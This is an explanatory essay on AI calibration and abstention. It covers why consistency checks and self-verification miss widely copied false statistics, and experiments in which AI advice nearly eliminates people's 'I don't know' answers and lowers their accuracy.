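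Scoring a model's calibration or abstention requires an answer key. A developer can check a model's estimate of a country's unemployment rate against official data, but nobody knows the true share of the world's biodiversity on Indigenous land. Training can teach caution about such figures only indirectly, when the model learns caution on questions with known answers and carries it over to the others. For some of these questions, the answer key should say "nobody has measured this", but somebody would first have to trace the figure back to find that out.

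### Figures the model is sure of

All of these methods rely on the model assigning lower confidence to false figures than to true ones. It often does so for figures it makes up, but it may assign high confidence to a false figure it learned in training, because that figure is consistent across the training text.

The two-answer check catches fabricated figures much more reliably than widely copied ones. If a model fabricated whole-number percentages from the bell curve centred on 27%, two independent answers would match exactly only about 5% of the time, so the check would stop nearly all of them. But if people had copied one sourceless figure so widely that the model gave it a probability of 98%, both answers would contain that figure about 96% of the time (0.98²), and the check would let it through. Even ten answers would all match about 82% of the time.

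A higher threshold would not help either. With a penalty of 9 points for errors, the model should answer whenever its confidence is above 90%, and here its confidence is 98%. The model might even be perfectly calibrated in the sense that matters for pretraining, because 98% of the texts give that figure.

Asking the model to check its own answer has the same problem. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had models change one detail in a true sentence, such as making a Scottish musician Irish, then tested whether they could spot the false version. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered directly and 58.2% when it reasoned step by step. It did better on subjects with more Wikipedia readers, catching over 80% in geography and business but less than 40% for people and entertainment.

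These models are old, and newer ones would surely catch more. But Kadotani and colleagues' explanation probably still holds: reasoning helps a model recall facts from its weights and compare them with the sentence. If the weights contain the false figure, the comparison will confirm it. On this account, a model would be better at noticing that someone had changed the biodiversity claim from 80% to 60% than at noticing that the 80% had no basis.

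Grading can reinforce such a figure. If a developer had based a test question on the World Bank report, the answer key would have listed 80%, and a model that answered "nobody knows" would have lost the point. Even a careful developer might have made this mistake, since a fact-checking service rated the claim true.

It might work better to test the model's confidence in a figure's origin, which is the part of the claim that matters, than in the figure itself. A tester could ask many times who first measured the 80%, how, and in what year. A model that always gives the same number might name a different study each time, and that inconsistency would be a reason to look further. The test could fail when the citation has been copied along with the figure, as it was from the World Bank report. It could also raise false alarms about genuine figures whose original source few pages cite. Researchers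 could try it on figures whose history they already know.

### What people do with the answer

A model that abstained more often would leave people more questions to deal with themselves, and people can also say "I don't know". In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone was asked the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants could also get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash.

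The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the advice would nearly always be wrong. This made the results easier to interpret, because if the advice had been good, it might have been sensible for participants to stop saying "I don't know".

In three of the experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer:

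| Experiment | Participants | No AI | With AI | No AI, with money at stake | With AI and money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live advice on request | 314 | 36% | 6% | not tested | not tested |
| 1b: prepared advice on request | 310 | 44% | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| 2: also asked for confidence | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes with each question | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
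| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers in every experiment, including the fourth, in which nobody had asked for advice. The fourth experiment most closely resembles seeing an AI summary at the top of a page of search results.

The participants with AI also did worse. In the experiments that measured correctness, people with no money at stake got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it. Those with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Yet their confidence averaged 75.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 29.6 without AI. Only the second experiment asked about confidence, and people there declined unusually few questions even without AI. The researchers suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged guessing.

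A wrong answer cost participants as much as a right one earned, so they should have answered only when they thought they were more likely right than wrong. This is the same rule as a confidence threshold of 50%. In the second experiment, people with AI got 17% right, declined 2% and so got about 81% wrong. At those rates, they would lose about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

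Money helped somewhat. When AI was available, people with money at stake asked for advice less often and got more answers right. In the third and fourth experiments, they also declined to answer more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no significant evidence of this.

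The questions were about films, not statistics, and it is unclear whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily with an assistant that was usually right. They might do so more readily, since they would have more reason to trust it. Three stronger models that the researchers tried often got most of the film questions right, although all three failed on the hardest one. The experiments also did not include an assistant that admitted it did not know. Including one would show whether a model's abstention makes people more willing to abstain or just sends them elsewhere for a number.

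*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) offers some evidence that people respond to milder expressions of doubt when these are attached to actual errors. When the researchers hedged all of an AI partner's wrong contributions and none of its correct ones, people's acceptance of the wrong ones fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

The researchers then placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, and 69% of the hedged contributions were wrong. Acceptance of those errors fell less, from 57% to 41%. Acceptance of correct contributions that were hedged fell from 87% to 49%, while acceptance of unhedged errors rose from 56% to 62%. None of the differences from the version without hedges was statistically significant, so the rise in particular may be due to chance. If the rise is real, it would matter most for inherited figures,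 because a model that hedges its guesses but states the 80% biodiversity claim plainly would make that claim look more reliable than if it hedged nothing.
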